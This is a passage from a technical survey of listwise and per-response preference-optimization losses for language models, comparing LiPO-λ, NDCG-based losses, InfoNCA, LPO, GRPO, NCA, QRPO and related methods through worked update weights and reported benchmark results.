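Unlike ListMLE, the all-pairs loss does not come from a probability model of rankings. It treats the six pairs in a list of four as six independent contests, which can end in 64 ways. Only 24 of these correspond to an order. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With equal scores, the 24 orders have a total probability of 0.375. The loss can still work, but the statistical argument for fitting whole rankings doesn't apply to it.

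### When the order is not enough

The main objection to all these losses is that they ignore the size of the rewards. Liu, Qin and colleagues give two lists, one with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. ListMLE starts with the same weights on both: +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83.

Rankings from many people would reduce the problem, as they do for the one-against-rest loss, because disagreements about the second list would push in opposite directions and largely cancel. With a reward model, the loss has to get the information about size directly from the labels.

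Liu, Qin and colleagues' own method, LiPO-λ, does this by giving each pair a weight. It uses LambdaLoss, a ranking loss from search-engine research, and builds on a standard measure of ranking quality, *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG):

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{G_i}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)},\qquad G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the response's label, between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is its rank by the model's current scores. A good response contributes most when ranked first, where the divisor is 1, and less when ranked fourth, where it is 2.32.

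If two responses swap places, DCG changes by the difference in their gains times the difference in their discounts. LiPO-λ uses the size of that change as the weight of the pair:

$$L_{\lambda}=-\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

In the shared example, with the rewards as labels, all scores start at zero, so we assume that tiny differences make the model rank the responses A, B, C, D. A's gain is $2^1-1=1$ and D's is $2^0-1=0$, a difference of 1. The discounts are $1/\log_2 2=1$ for first place and $1/\log_2 5=0.43$ for fourth, a difference of 0.57. The weight for A and D is therefore $1\times0.57=0.57$. For C and D, the gains differ by 0.23 and the discounts by 0.07, so the weight is only 0.016.

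Multiplying each pair's push of 0.5 by its weight gives the LiPO-λ columns below. The last column shows the result if the tiny differences put the responses in reverse order.

| Response | Reward | ListMLE | All pairs | LiPO-λ, model ranks A, B, C, D | LiPO-λ, model ranks D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.75 | +1.50 | +0.52 | +0.37 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.42 | +0.50 | +0.06 | +0.21 |
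| C | 0.3 | −0.08 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| D | 0.0 | −1.08 | −1.50 | −0.37 | −0.51 |

LiPO-λ pushes hardest on the response ranked first. It pushes A up when A is first, and D down when D is first. When the order is already right, B gets hardly any net push, because the downward push from its comparison with A nearly cancels the upward push from its comparisons with C and D. The comparison with A involves first place, so it gets more weight than the small difference in gain between them would suggest.

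If the model already has the best and worst responses in the right order, that pair gets a weight of 0.49 in the first list from the objection. In the second list, where the responses are nearly interchangeable, it gets 0.0098, about a fiftieth as much. This works only if the labels are on a sensible scale. If a reward model returned 10 and 8, the gains would differ by 768, and that pair would outweigh the rest of the batch. Liu, Qin and colleagues avoid this by using average winning probabilities as labels.

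Jin and colleagues name one of the losses in LarPO after LambdaRank, the ranking method behind these pair weights. But their formula has no pair weights in either the preprint or the conference version, and neither does the derivation in the preprint's appendix. As printed, the formula is the all-pairs loss, so unless their code differs, their "LambdaRank" results don't test the weighting in LiPO-λ. For this loss, they also take the top two responses as positives and the bottom two as negatives. If training compares only positives with negatives, four pairs remain, and the starting weights in the shared example become +1, +1, −1 and −1.

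### Training on the ranking metric itself

LiPO-λ uses DCG only to weight pairs. Other methods train on the metric directly, usually in its normalised form, NDCG, which is DCG divided by its value for the ideal order. In the shared example, NDCG is 1 for the order A, B, C, D. It falls to 0.99 if C and D swap places, to 0.94 if A and B do, and to 0.60 if the whole list is reversed.

The difficulty is that NDCG depends on the scores only through the ranks. A small change in a score usually leaves every rank as it was, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, get round this with a smooth substitute called NeuralNDCG. It replaces sorting with a table of weights $\hat P$, where $\hat P_{ij}$ is the share of place $i$ that response $j$ occupies:

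$$\hat P_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j-\sum_m|s_j-s_m|}{\tau}\right).$$

In this formula $\tau$ is a temperature, not a rank. For scores of 9, 5, 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the formula assigns 98 per cent of first place to the response scored 9 and 2 per cent to the one scored 5. The sorting becomes sharper as the temperature falls.

Each row of the table sums to one, but the columns might not, so one response could take up more than one place in total. Zhao, Wang and Yin therefore rescale the table until the columns also sum to one. Without this step, a small model's win rate over its starting version fell from 64 to 57 per cent. The rescaled table gives an average gain for each place, and the loss is the negative of the discounted sum of these gains divided by the ideal DCG.

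At the start of the shared example, all four responses share every place equally. With a temperature of 1, and taking the slope of the absolute value function at zero to be zero, the update weights are +0.15, +0.07, −0.08 and −0.14. Each weight is proportional to how far the response's gain is above or below the list's average, so the size of the rewards matters from the first step.

ApproxNDCG, another smooth substitute that Zhao, Wang and Yin also tested, keeps the formula for NDCG but replaces a response's rank with one plus a soft count of the responses that score higher. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) uses a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons between neighbours. Each comparison mixes the two responses in proportions that depend on the difference in their scores, instead of fully swapping them. The rows and columns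 of the resulting table each sum to one without rescaling. The method also replaces the implicit score with the average log-probability per token plus a margin that depends on rank, so its results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

Zhao, Wang and Yin argue that NDCG has an advantage over DPO because it reaches its maximum only when the whole order is right. For a single pair, a DPO loss below $\log 2$ guarantees the right order, but the average over many pairs can be below $\log 2$ while some of them are in the wrong order. However, each wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so if the sum over all pairs is below $\log 2$, every pair is in the right order.

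More importantly, the two losses behave differently when the scores are far apart. The all-pairs loss corrects most strongly the pairs that the model has badly wrong. The smooth version of NDCG flattens out once the gaps are large compared with the temperature, even if the order is wrong, so a confident mistake may get almost no correction. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin found that models often got worse as the substitute came closer to the true metric. They suggest these flat regions as one reason. Another is that a sharp metric enforces an order among good responses with nearly equal labels, which can make some of them less likely.

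NDCG addresses the objection about size to the same extent as LiPO-λ. Reversing the list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 lowers NDCG to 0.61, while reversing the one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 lowers it only to 0.99. But in both methods the labels affect how hard training pushes the scores apart without setting how far apart they should end up. LiPO-λ would keep widening the gap between the scores of the responses labelled 0.51 and 0.49 for as long as training lasted, only more slowly than for those labelled 0.99 and 0.01.

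## Matching a distribution built from the rewards

In a reward-matching loss, the rewards also decide how far apart the scores should end up. The loss turns the rewards in a list into target shares that add up to one, and training changes the model until its own shares of the list agree with them. InfoNCA, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses a softmax for both sets of shares:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_j/\tau)},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j)},\qquad L_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log p_i.$$

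Here $q_i$ is the target share of response $i$, $p_i$ is the model's share, and $\tau$ now stands for the *reward temperature*. A lower temperature gives the best response a larger share of the target. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares and is smallest when they are equal. Search-engine researchers have used the same formula since 2007 in ListNet, a ranking method. Liu, Qin and colleagues tried a softmax loss of this type in LiPO and got weak results.

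Because the target shares add up to one, the loss equals $-\sum_i q_i s_i+\log\sum_j\exp(s_j)$, and the update weight is simply the target share minus the model's share:

$$w_i=q_i-p_i.$$

In the shared example, every model share starts at 0.25. The table gives the target at a temperature of 0.5 and the starting weights at four temperatures.

| Response | Reward | Target share, $\tau=0.5$ | Weight, $\tau=1$ | Weight, $\tau=0.5$ | Weight, $\tau=0.1$ | Weight, $\tau\to0$ |
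|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.49 | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.63 | +0.75 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.33 | +0.06 | +0.08 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The weights reach zero when the gap between any two scores equals the gap between their rewards divided by $\tau$. At a temperature of 0.5, A's score should end up 2 above D's and 0.4 above B's. If A's score reaches 3 while the others are still at 0, its weight becomes −0.38 and the loss lowers the score. In the two lists from the previous section, the best response should finish 1.96 above the worst when the labels are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, but only 0.04 above it when they are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

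Like every relative loss, InfoNCA does not constrain the overall level of the scores. Chen and colleagues found that even the best responses could become less likely during training, so they also designed NCA, a per-response loss.

### Why a softmax of the rewards

InfoNCE's argument from Bayes' rule does not hold for the one-against-rest loss, but Chen and colleagues recover it for InfoNCA. Suppose that one response in the list came from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ and the other $K-1$ came from the reference policy. The probability that response $i$ is the one from $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$. With $\tau$ as the temperature of the ideal policy, this ratio is $\exp(r_i/\tau)$ divided by a constant that all the responses share, so the probability is exactly $q_i$. If the trained model replaces the ideal policy and $\beta=1$, the same reasoning gives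 $p_i$.

Nobody can sample from the ideal policy, so Chen and colleagues start from a list written entirely by the reference policy and weight each response by $\exp(r_i/\tau)/Z(x)$, estimating $Z(x)$ from the same list. This estimate changes how much each list counts in training but not the solution for a sufficiently flexible model, because scores with the right gaps between them minimise the loss on every list at once. The same reasoning covers lists written by other models, which matters in practice because several different models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback.

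For other values of $\beta$, matching the target multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/(\beta\tau))$. The final policy therefore depends on the product $\beta\tau$, while the starting weights depend only on $\tau$.

### From a soft target to a hard one

As the temperature approaches zero, the target distribution puts all its probability on the best response, and InfoNCA becomes the one-against-rest loss. The change is visible in B's starting weight, which is positive at temperatures above about 0.19 and negative below.

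The limit is different when several responses tie for the top reward. A temperature near zero then splits the target equally among them, which gives Mult-DPO's loss divided by the number of preferred responses.

Chen and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.01 by default, which is very low for ratings from 0 to 10. A response rated half a point higher than another gets a target share $e^{50}$ times as large. Even if the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its share is still 148 times as large. InfoNCA at this temperature is nearly a one-against-rest loss that can handle ties, and the size of the gaps between ratings has almost no effect. Chen and colleagues also tried temperatures up to 3.33 and found that performance depended more on $\beta$ than on $\tau$.

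The target can also combine several kinds of judgement. UltraFeedback rates each response on helpfulness, honesty and other criteria. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a set of target shares for each criterion and takes their weighted average. This can give a different target from averaging the rewards first. Suppose three responses have shares of 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19 on one criterion and 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19 on another. Averaging the shares gives the third response 0.19, but averaging the underlying rewards gives it 0.52, because averaging rewards penalises the other two responses more for their very low rating on one criterion.

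Sun and colleagues draw the criterion weights at random during training and say that users can change them later without retraining. But their formulas don't include the weights as an input to the model. The loss is linear in the target, so for a model that doesn't see the weights, drawing them at random is on average the same as training with their mean.

### Fresh responses and a moving reference

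InfoNCA trains on a fixed dataset, but in reasoning tasks with an automatic checker, developers usually sample new responses throughout training. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies reward matching to this setting. In each round, the current model writes eight responses per prompt, the checker assigns each one a reward, and the model takes a few gradient steps towards the target. $\beta$ is 1, and the reference policy is the model that wrote the list, so all scores start each round at zero.

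Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO) derives its target from the objective in the background section, restricted to the $K$ sampled responses:

$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i r_i-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{\mathrm{old}}).$$

Here $p^{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model's set of shares before the update. The solution is $q_i\propto p_i^{\mathrm{old}}\exp(r_i/\tau)$. Its normalizing constant is a sum of only $K$ terms, whereas a sum over all possible texts would be intractable. When the current model generated the list, $p_i^{\mathrm{old}}=1/K$ for every response, so the target is the same softmax as InfoNCA's.

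Qu and colleagues prove that reaching the target raises the average reward over the list, with each response weighted by its share, unless the model is already at the target. In the shared example at a temperature of 0.5, this average rises from 0.53 to 0.78. The guarantee covers only the sampled responses, and the few gradient steps of one round will not normally bring the model to the target.

LPO has two versions, which measure the distance to the target in opposite directions. The forward version minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ and has InfoNCA's update weights, $q_i-p_i$. The reverse version minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. If we write $g_i=r_i/\tau-s_i$ for how far a score still has to rise, up to a constant, its weights for an on-policy list are

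$$w_i=p_i\Big(g_i-\sum_{j}p_j g_j\Big).$$

At the start of the shared example, the reverse version's weights are +0.24, +0.14, −0.11 and −0.26, close to the forward version's. The versions differ more when a good response's score falls far below the others. If B's score has fallen to −4 while the others are at 0, the forward version gives B a weight of +0.32, but the reverse version gives it only +0.03 because the factor $p_i$ is tiny. For this reason, Qu and colleagues expect the forward version to preserve more variety among good responses.

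### GRPO as a step towards a target

The reverse version is closely related to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. The result is the response's *advantage*. GRPO raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, without defining a target distribution.

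Qu and colleagues prove that this push is a reverse-KL step towards a softmax of the rewards. If the current model wrote the responses, every $s_i$ is zero and every $p_i$ is $1/K$. Substituting these values and $\tau=\sigma$ into the reverse weights gives

$$w_i=\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

which is GRPO's advantage divided by the group size. (The match assumes that a response's log-probability is an average over its tokens, as in GRPO.) Subtracting the mean has no effect on the target, because a softmax ignores a constant added to every reward. Dividing by the standard deviation sets the temperature. In the shared example, $\sigma$ is 0.40 and GRPO's weights are +0.30, +0.17, −0.14 and −0.33.

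GRPO is therefore a relative loss, with weights that sum to zero, when the samples are on-policy. But GRPO usually takes more than one step per batch, and after the first step the model has changed from the one that generated the responses. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one.

Suppose a step makes A 10 per cent more likely and D 10 per cent less likely. GRPO's weight for A grows from +0.30 to +0.33, while D's shrinks from −0.33 to −0.30, so the four weights now sum to +0.06. An exact reverse-KL step would reduce A's weight to +0.29 because A has moved closer to its target, and the weights would still sum to zero. Qu and colleagues show that for small changes the discrepancy grows in proportion to the largest relative change in a response's probability. Their analysis leaves out clipping, which stops GRPO from moving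 a response's probability further once its ratio to the old probability is too far from one.

They also tested the result on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With exactly one update per batch, the learning curves of GRPO and reverse LPO were nearly identical, as expected from the proof. Forward LPO learned faster early on and kept more variety.

Two variants of GRPO differ from it mainly in temperature. Dr.GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its temperature is fixed at 1, while MaxRL divides by the mean reward. If only one of eight responses passes, the implied target puts 28 per cent of the probability on that response under Dr.GRPO, 75 per cent under GRPO and 99.8 per cent under MaxRL. When most responses pass, MaxRL's target becomes much softer, but GRPO's becomes sharp again because the standard deviation is small when either very few or nearly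 all responses pass.

### Accuracy and variety in LPO's experiments

Qu and colleagues compared both versions of LPO with GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL, giving LPO the same temperature as the baseline each time. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, competition mathematics, programming and geometry problems with diagrams. With five combinations of model and task and three baselines, there were 15 comparisons for each version. They measured accuracy by the average success rate of single attempts and variety by pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

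On the training curves, each version had higher accuracy than its baseline in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The forward version had higher pass@k in all 15 and the reverse version in 11. The final scores on mathematics, in per cent, are averages over six benchmarks for accuracy and four for pass@k, with $k$ equal to 4 or 32:

| Method | Accuracy, 1.7B | Pass@k, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | Pass@k, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
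| GRPO | 32.5 | 42.1 | 47.6 | 54.5 |
| Forward LPO, same temperature | 35.3 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| Reverse LPO, same temperature | 35.0 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 56.5 |
| Dr.GRPO | 32.2 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 60.4 |
| Forward LPO, same temperature | 33.4 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 59.4 |
| Reverse LPO, same temperature | 32.9 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
| MaxRL | 32.4 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 58.2 |
| Forward LPO, same temperature | 35.0 | 45.6 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
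| Reverse LPO, same temperature | 33.6 | 45.0 | 50.6 | 60.3 |

The gains over GRPO and MaxRL are fairly consistent, but those over Dr.GRPO are not. With the larger model, Dr.GRPO had the best pass@k of its group and outperformed the reverse version on both measures. The scores have no error bars, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so differences of about a point may be noise.

Both versions generally kept the model's outputs more random than the baselines did and had smaller, steadier gradients. In a larger run with a 14-billion-parameter model and 53,000 problems, the forward version took 70 steps to match the best score that GRPO reached in 200.

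Qu and colleagues attribute the forward version's higher pass@k to its resistance to dropping good responses. That can't be the whole explanation. The scores return to zero in every round, and the main experiments made only two updates per round, so a score has little time to fall far. The weights at the start of a round suggest another cause. For eight responses and GRPO's temperature, they are:

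| Responses that pass | GRPO: each success | GRPO: each failure | Forward LPO: each success | Forward LPO: each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.33 | −0.05 | +0.62 | −0.09 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.13 | −0.13 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.05 | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.12 |

The forward version pushes a lone success nearly twice as hard as GRPO does, and a lone failure about a third as hard. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, which should especially help pass@k.

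Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion with a loss very close to forward LPO. In a simplified problem with ten possible answers, where the right answer had a probability of 0.1, the target-matching loss updated the model 0.73 times as strongly as supervised training on the right answer, and GRPO 0.33 times as strongly. The advantage of target matching was largest when successes were rare. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both methods ended at about 85 to 87 per cent. On a graph-colouring task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed near zero for 300 steps with GRPO but reached about 0.96 with target matching.

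Normalizing the model's probabilities over the list also matters, separately from the choice of target. Qu and colleagues kept the target shares but used them as fixed weights in ordinary supervised training, with the loss $-\sum_i q_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. This loss never stops pushing up the probability of every response, including the worst. It did much worse than both LPO and GRPO on mathematics.

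### GVPO and LIRE

Two other methods can be compared with the losses above by their update weights. *GVPO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) fits the scores to the rewards by squared error after subtracting the list's average from each. *LIRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) maximises the average reward over the list, weighted by the model's shares. The table includes both, with the reward temperature at 1, so that $g_i=r_i-s_i$. For LIRE, it uses the raw rewards and assumes that the four responses start out equally probable.

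| Loss | Update weight | A at the start | A when its score is 3 and the others are at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, forward LPO | $q_i-p_i$ | +0.12 | −0.50 |
| Reverse LPO | $p_i\,(g_i-\sum_j p_j g_j)$ | +0.12 | −0.27 |
| GVPO | $g_i-\frac1K\sum_j g_j$ | +0.48 | −1.78 |
| LIRE | $p_i\,(r_i-\sum_j p_j r_j)$ | +0.12 | +0.07 |

GVPO has the same target gaps as InfoNCA at this temperature, but its weights grow without limit as the scores move away from the target. Zhang and colleagues prove that its only optimum is the ideal policy, whichever model wrote the responses, provided that this model could have written any text the reference policy could. Relative losses leave the overall level of the scores free, but the optimum is still unique because the theorem averages over all possible responses, whose probabilities must add up to one. This fixes the level, which a training set with a few responses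 per prompt doesn't do.

In their experiments, the target also helped keep training stable. GVPO weights each response by its reward minus its current score, both measured relative to the list's average. When Zhang and colleagues removed the score from this weight, training diverged after about a tenth of the steps. Over ten runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 77.4 per cent on the MATH500 benchmark, against 76.3 for GRPO, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

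LIRE has no target gaps. Its weights are those of reverse LPO without the score, so it keeps raising A's share of the list until that share reaches 100%. It also has no reference policy. When Zhu and colleagues used pairs of responses to train a model that had not been through supervised fine-tuning, it sometimes collapsed into repeated, meaningless words. They suggest adding a supervised loss to prevent this.

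LIRE and Kaddour's method compute the model's shares from the probabilities of the responses themselves, without dividing by those of a reference or sampling policy. This can cause problems with long texts. If two responses have log-probabilities of −50 and −80, the first has almost the entire share, and training does little to change the probability of either, whatever their rewards. LIRE reduces the problem by dividing the log-probabilities by a temperature of its own. Its win rate, as judged by reward models, rose from 80 per cent at a temperature of 1 to 86 per cent at 5, and fell to 76 per cent at 20.

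### How much the reward numbers mean

The main objection to reward matching is that its target depends on the exact values of the rewards. If a reward model returned 10, 8, 3 and 0 for the shared example, a temperature of 0.5 would put 98 per cent of the target probability on A, and B's weight would start at −0.23. Distortions in the rewards can change the weights even when they preserve the order. Raising C's reward from 0.3 to 0.7 moves its weight under InfoNCA from −0.13 to −0.02, but leaves ListMLE's weights unchanged.

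Small errors in the rewards, however, have little effect on InfoNCA. If the judge gives B a reward of 1.01, just above A's, the one-against-rest loss swaps their weights, whereas InfoNCA gives both a weight of +0.17.

Some rewards have a natural scale. With a well-calibrated Bradley–Terry reward model, the difference between two responses' rewards predicts how often people prefer one to the other. If people also choose from longer lists according to Plackett–Luce, then at a temperature of 1 each response's target share is the proportion of people who would pick it first. Many reward models are not that well calibrated, and a chatbot's ratings can't be interpreted this way.

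The usual solution is to rescale the rewards within each list. Kaddour standardises them as GRPO does, so that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give the same target as 100, 0 and −100, and finds little need to tune the temperature afterwards. LIRE instead applies a softmax to the rewards, which removes a constant offset but not a difference in scale.

Standardising, however, discards the absolute size of the gaps between labels, which is the information that distinguishes reward matching from the ranking losses. Labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. In both lists the best response then gets 72 per cent of the target at a temperature of 1. Standardising preserves only the relative spacing within the list, such as whether the middle response is closer to the best or to the worst. Kaddour acknowledges the risk with the example of a list in which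 one response scores 0.001 and the others 0. With eight responses, that one gets 75 per cent of the target, as much as if it had scored 1.

This loss of information hardly matters with a pass/fail checker, since the gap between a success and a failure is always the same, but with a reward model, standardising can turn small random differences between equally good responses into strong training signals. As a compromise, a variant of REINFORCE++ subtracts each list's mean but divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which Qu and colleagues interpret as a single temperature for all the lists in it. The two example lists would then keep their 49-fold difference in spread, although a few lists with extreme rewards could flatten the targets of all the others.

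## Scoring each response on its own

A per-response loss can control the overall level of the scores, which InfoNCA and the other relative losses do not constrain. The simplest per-response losses only raise scores.

### Training on good responses

Supervised fine-tuning on the best response minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)$ and does not use the rest of the list. In the shared example, A gets a weight of +1 no matter how likely it becomes, and the other three responses get 0.

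*Reward-weighted likelihood* uses the whole list, with InfoNCA's target shares as fixed weights on the log-probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the weights are +0.49, +0.33, +0.12 and +0.07, so the loss pushes up the probability of even the worst response. With unlimited responses from the reference policy, the best fit would be the ideal policy $\pi^*$, because probabilities must sum to one and D would lose probability to responses with larger weights. With only four responses per prompt, this constraint has little effect, since all four can gain probability from texts outside the list. This probably explains why the loss did badly in Qu and colleagues' tests on mathematics.

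Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, propose a loss for pairs, MMPO, that also begins with two upward pushes. Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, each plus a fixed offset computed from the reference policy. The main term is $-\log(e^a+e^b)$, which raises both responses, and the higher-scoring one more. The published code adds a second term, similar to DPO's, to separate them. But the two terms simplify:

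$$-\log(e^a+e^b)-\log\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b}=-a.$$

The rejected response drops out completely, and what remains is fine-tuning on the preferred response. Najafi and Fyshe found MMPO competitive with DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and less sensitive to $\beta$. If they ran the code as printed, the second finding is no surprise, because $\beta$ appears only in the constant offset. (Whether failed responses add anything to training on successes is a separate question.)

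### How NCA works

NCA can push a response down as well as up. Its derivation starts with a response that came, with equal chances, from either the ideal policy or the reference policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the ideal policy is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

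With the trained model in place of the ideal policy and $\beta=1$, this probability is $\sigma(s)$. The language model thus doubles as a classifier that predicts which policy wrote a response. To train it, Chen and colleagues need samples from both policies. They treat the list as samples from the reference policy and, as in InfoNCA, reweight the same responses to stand in for samples from the ideal one. The result is

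$$L_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[q_i\log\sigma(s_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-s_i)\Big].$$

The first term pushes a score up and the second pushes it down. "Noise contrastive" refers to the contrast between the two policies, with the reference policy as the noise, so the loss compares each response's probability only with its own probability before training. The loss still compares the rewards with each other, because $q_i$ depends on the whole list.

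Differentiating gives the update weights:

$$w_i=q_i\,\sigma(-s_i)-\frac1K\,\sigma(s_i).$$

When every score is zero, this equals $\tfrac12(q_i-\tfrac1K)$, half of InfoNCA's weight, so the two losses start training in the same direction. Their directions differ once the scores change, as the table shows for a temperature of 0.5. The last column gives the score at which each NCA weight reaches zero.

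| Response | InfoNCA, all scores at 0 | NCA, all scores at 0 | InfoNCA, all scores at −1 | NCA, all scores at −1 | NCA's target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.29 | +0.67 |
| B | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.17 | +0.27 |
| C | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.13 | +0.02 | −0.73 |
| D | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.02 | −1.33 |

If all four scores fall by 1, InfoNCA's weights don't change, but NCA pushes three of the four responses up. NCA's target scores are $\log(Kq_i)$, so A should end up 1.95 times as likely as before training and D 0.26 times as likely. The gaps between these target scores are the same as InfoNCA's. The best response's share of the target is never below $1/K$, so its target score is never below zero.

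This level is only a rough estimate of the right one. Because NCA estimates $Z(x)$ from the list itself, no target can exceed $\log K$, however good the response is. If all the responses get the same reward, every target is zero, so the model learns nothing from a list of eight correct programs. The argument about the classifier also requires $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$ the target scores stay the same, but A would have to become about 800 times as likely.

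### Other fixed targets

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gets an absolute target without estimating $Z(x)$ from the list. For the ideal policy, a response's score equals $r-\beta\log Z(x)$, so a model could learn each score by ordinary regression if $Z(x)$ were known. But $Z(x)$ is hard to estimate because it is an average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, which a few very high rewards dominate. For normally distributed rewards and $\beta=0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

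They replace each reward with its quantile $u$, the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. Quantiles of a continuous reward are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like, so $Z(x)$ is known exactly:

$$L_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\big(u-\beta\log Z-s\big)^2,\qquad Z=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1).$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the target score is $u-0.77$, so a response's probability rises only if it beats 77 per cent of what the reference policy would write. Unlike NCA, QRPO can raise the probability of every response in a good list, or lower that of every response in a bad one. But developers must sample and score extra responses to estimate the quantiles, and the basic version ignores how far apart the rewards are. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO raised the pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9 per cent to 32.7, while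 DPO raised it to 30.2. The difference between the two methods is modest given errors of 1.0 and 1.4 points.

Per-response losses can also work with labels that mark each response as good or bad. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) introduces RDRO, which assumes that a fraction $\alpha$ of the reference policy's responses are good. With $\beta=1$, a good response gets the weight $1-(1+\alpha)\sigma(s)$ and a bad one gets $-(1-\alpha)\sigma(s)$. The loss stops pushing up a good response's probability once the response is $1/\alpha$ times as likely as under the reference policy. With $\alpha=0.5$, this is exactly NCA for a pair in the limit of zero temperature, although the two methods are derived quite differently.

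Takahashi and colleagues compared RDRO with KTO, an older per-response method for the same labels. On a dataset with only one labelled response per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.3 per cent with RDRO and 9.3 per cent with KTO. On a dataset with both a good and a bad response per prompt, which also allows DPO, RDRO beat DPO with the same Llama model (17.1 to 16.0) but lost to it with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (8.8 to 12.4). Liu, Qin and colleagues also included per-response losses in their LiPO experiments.

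### Why preferred responses become less likely

Chen and colleagues (2024) used UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, for their experiments on pairs of responses. The likelihood of the preferred answers fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training. The table shows the average scores, in per cent, on eight reasoning, programming and mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
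|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Nearly three quarters of NCA's lead with the smaller model comes from two sets of elementary word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. With the larger model, NCA mainly avoided the damage that DPO did. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the falling likelihood, but they didn't test this separately from the other differences between the losses.

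A relative loss allows both scores to fall. Suppose that A's score has dropped to −1 and D's to −5. A is now less likely than before training, but DPO's weights are only ±0.02 because the gap between the scores is already wide. Pairwise NCA would give A a weight of +0.60. However, the fact that a relative loss allows the scores to fall doesn't explain why they drift down rather than up.

One cause is that responses share parameters. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability. A small gradient step changes A's log-probability in proportion to

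$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,g_A\cdot g_i.$$

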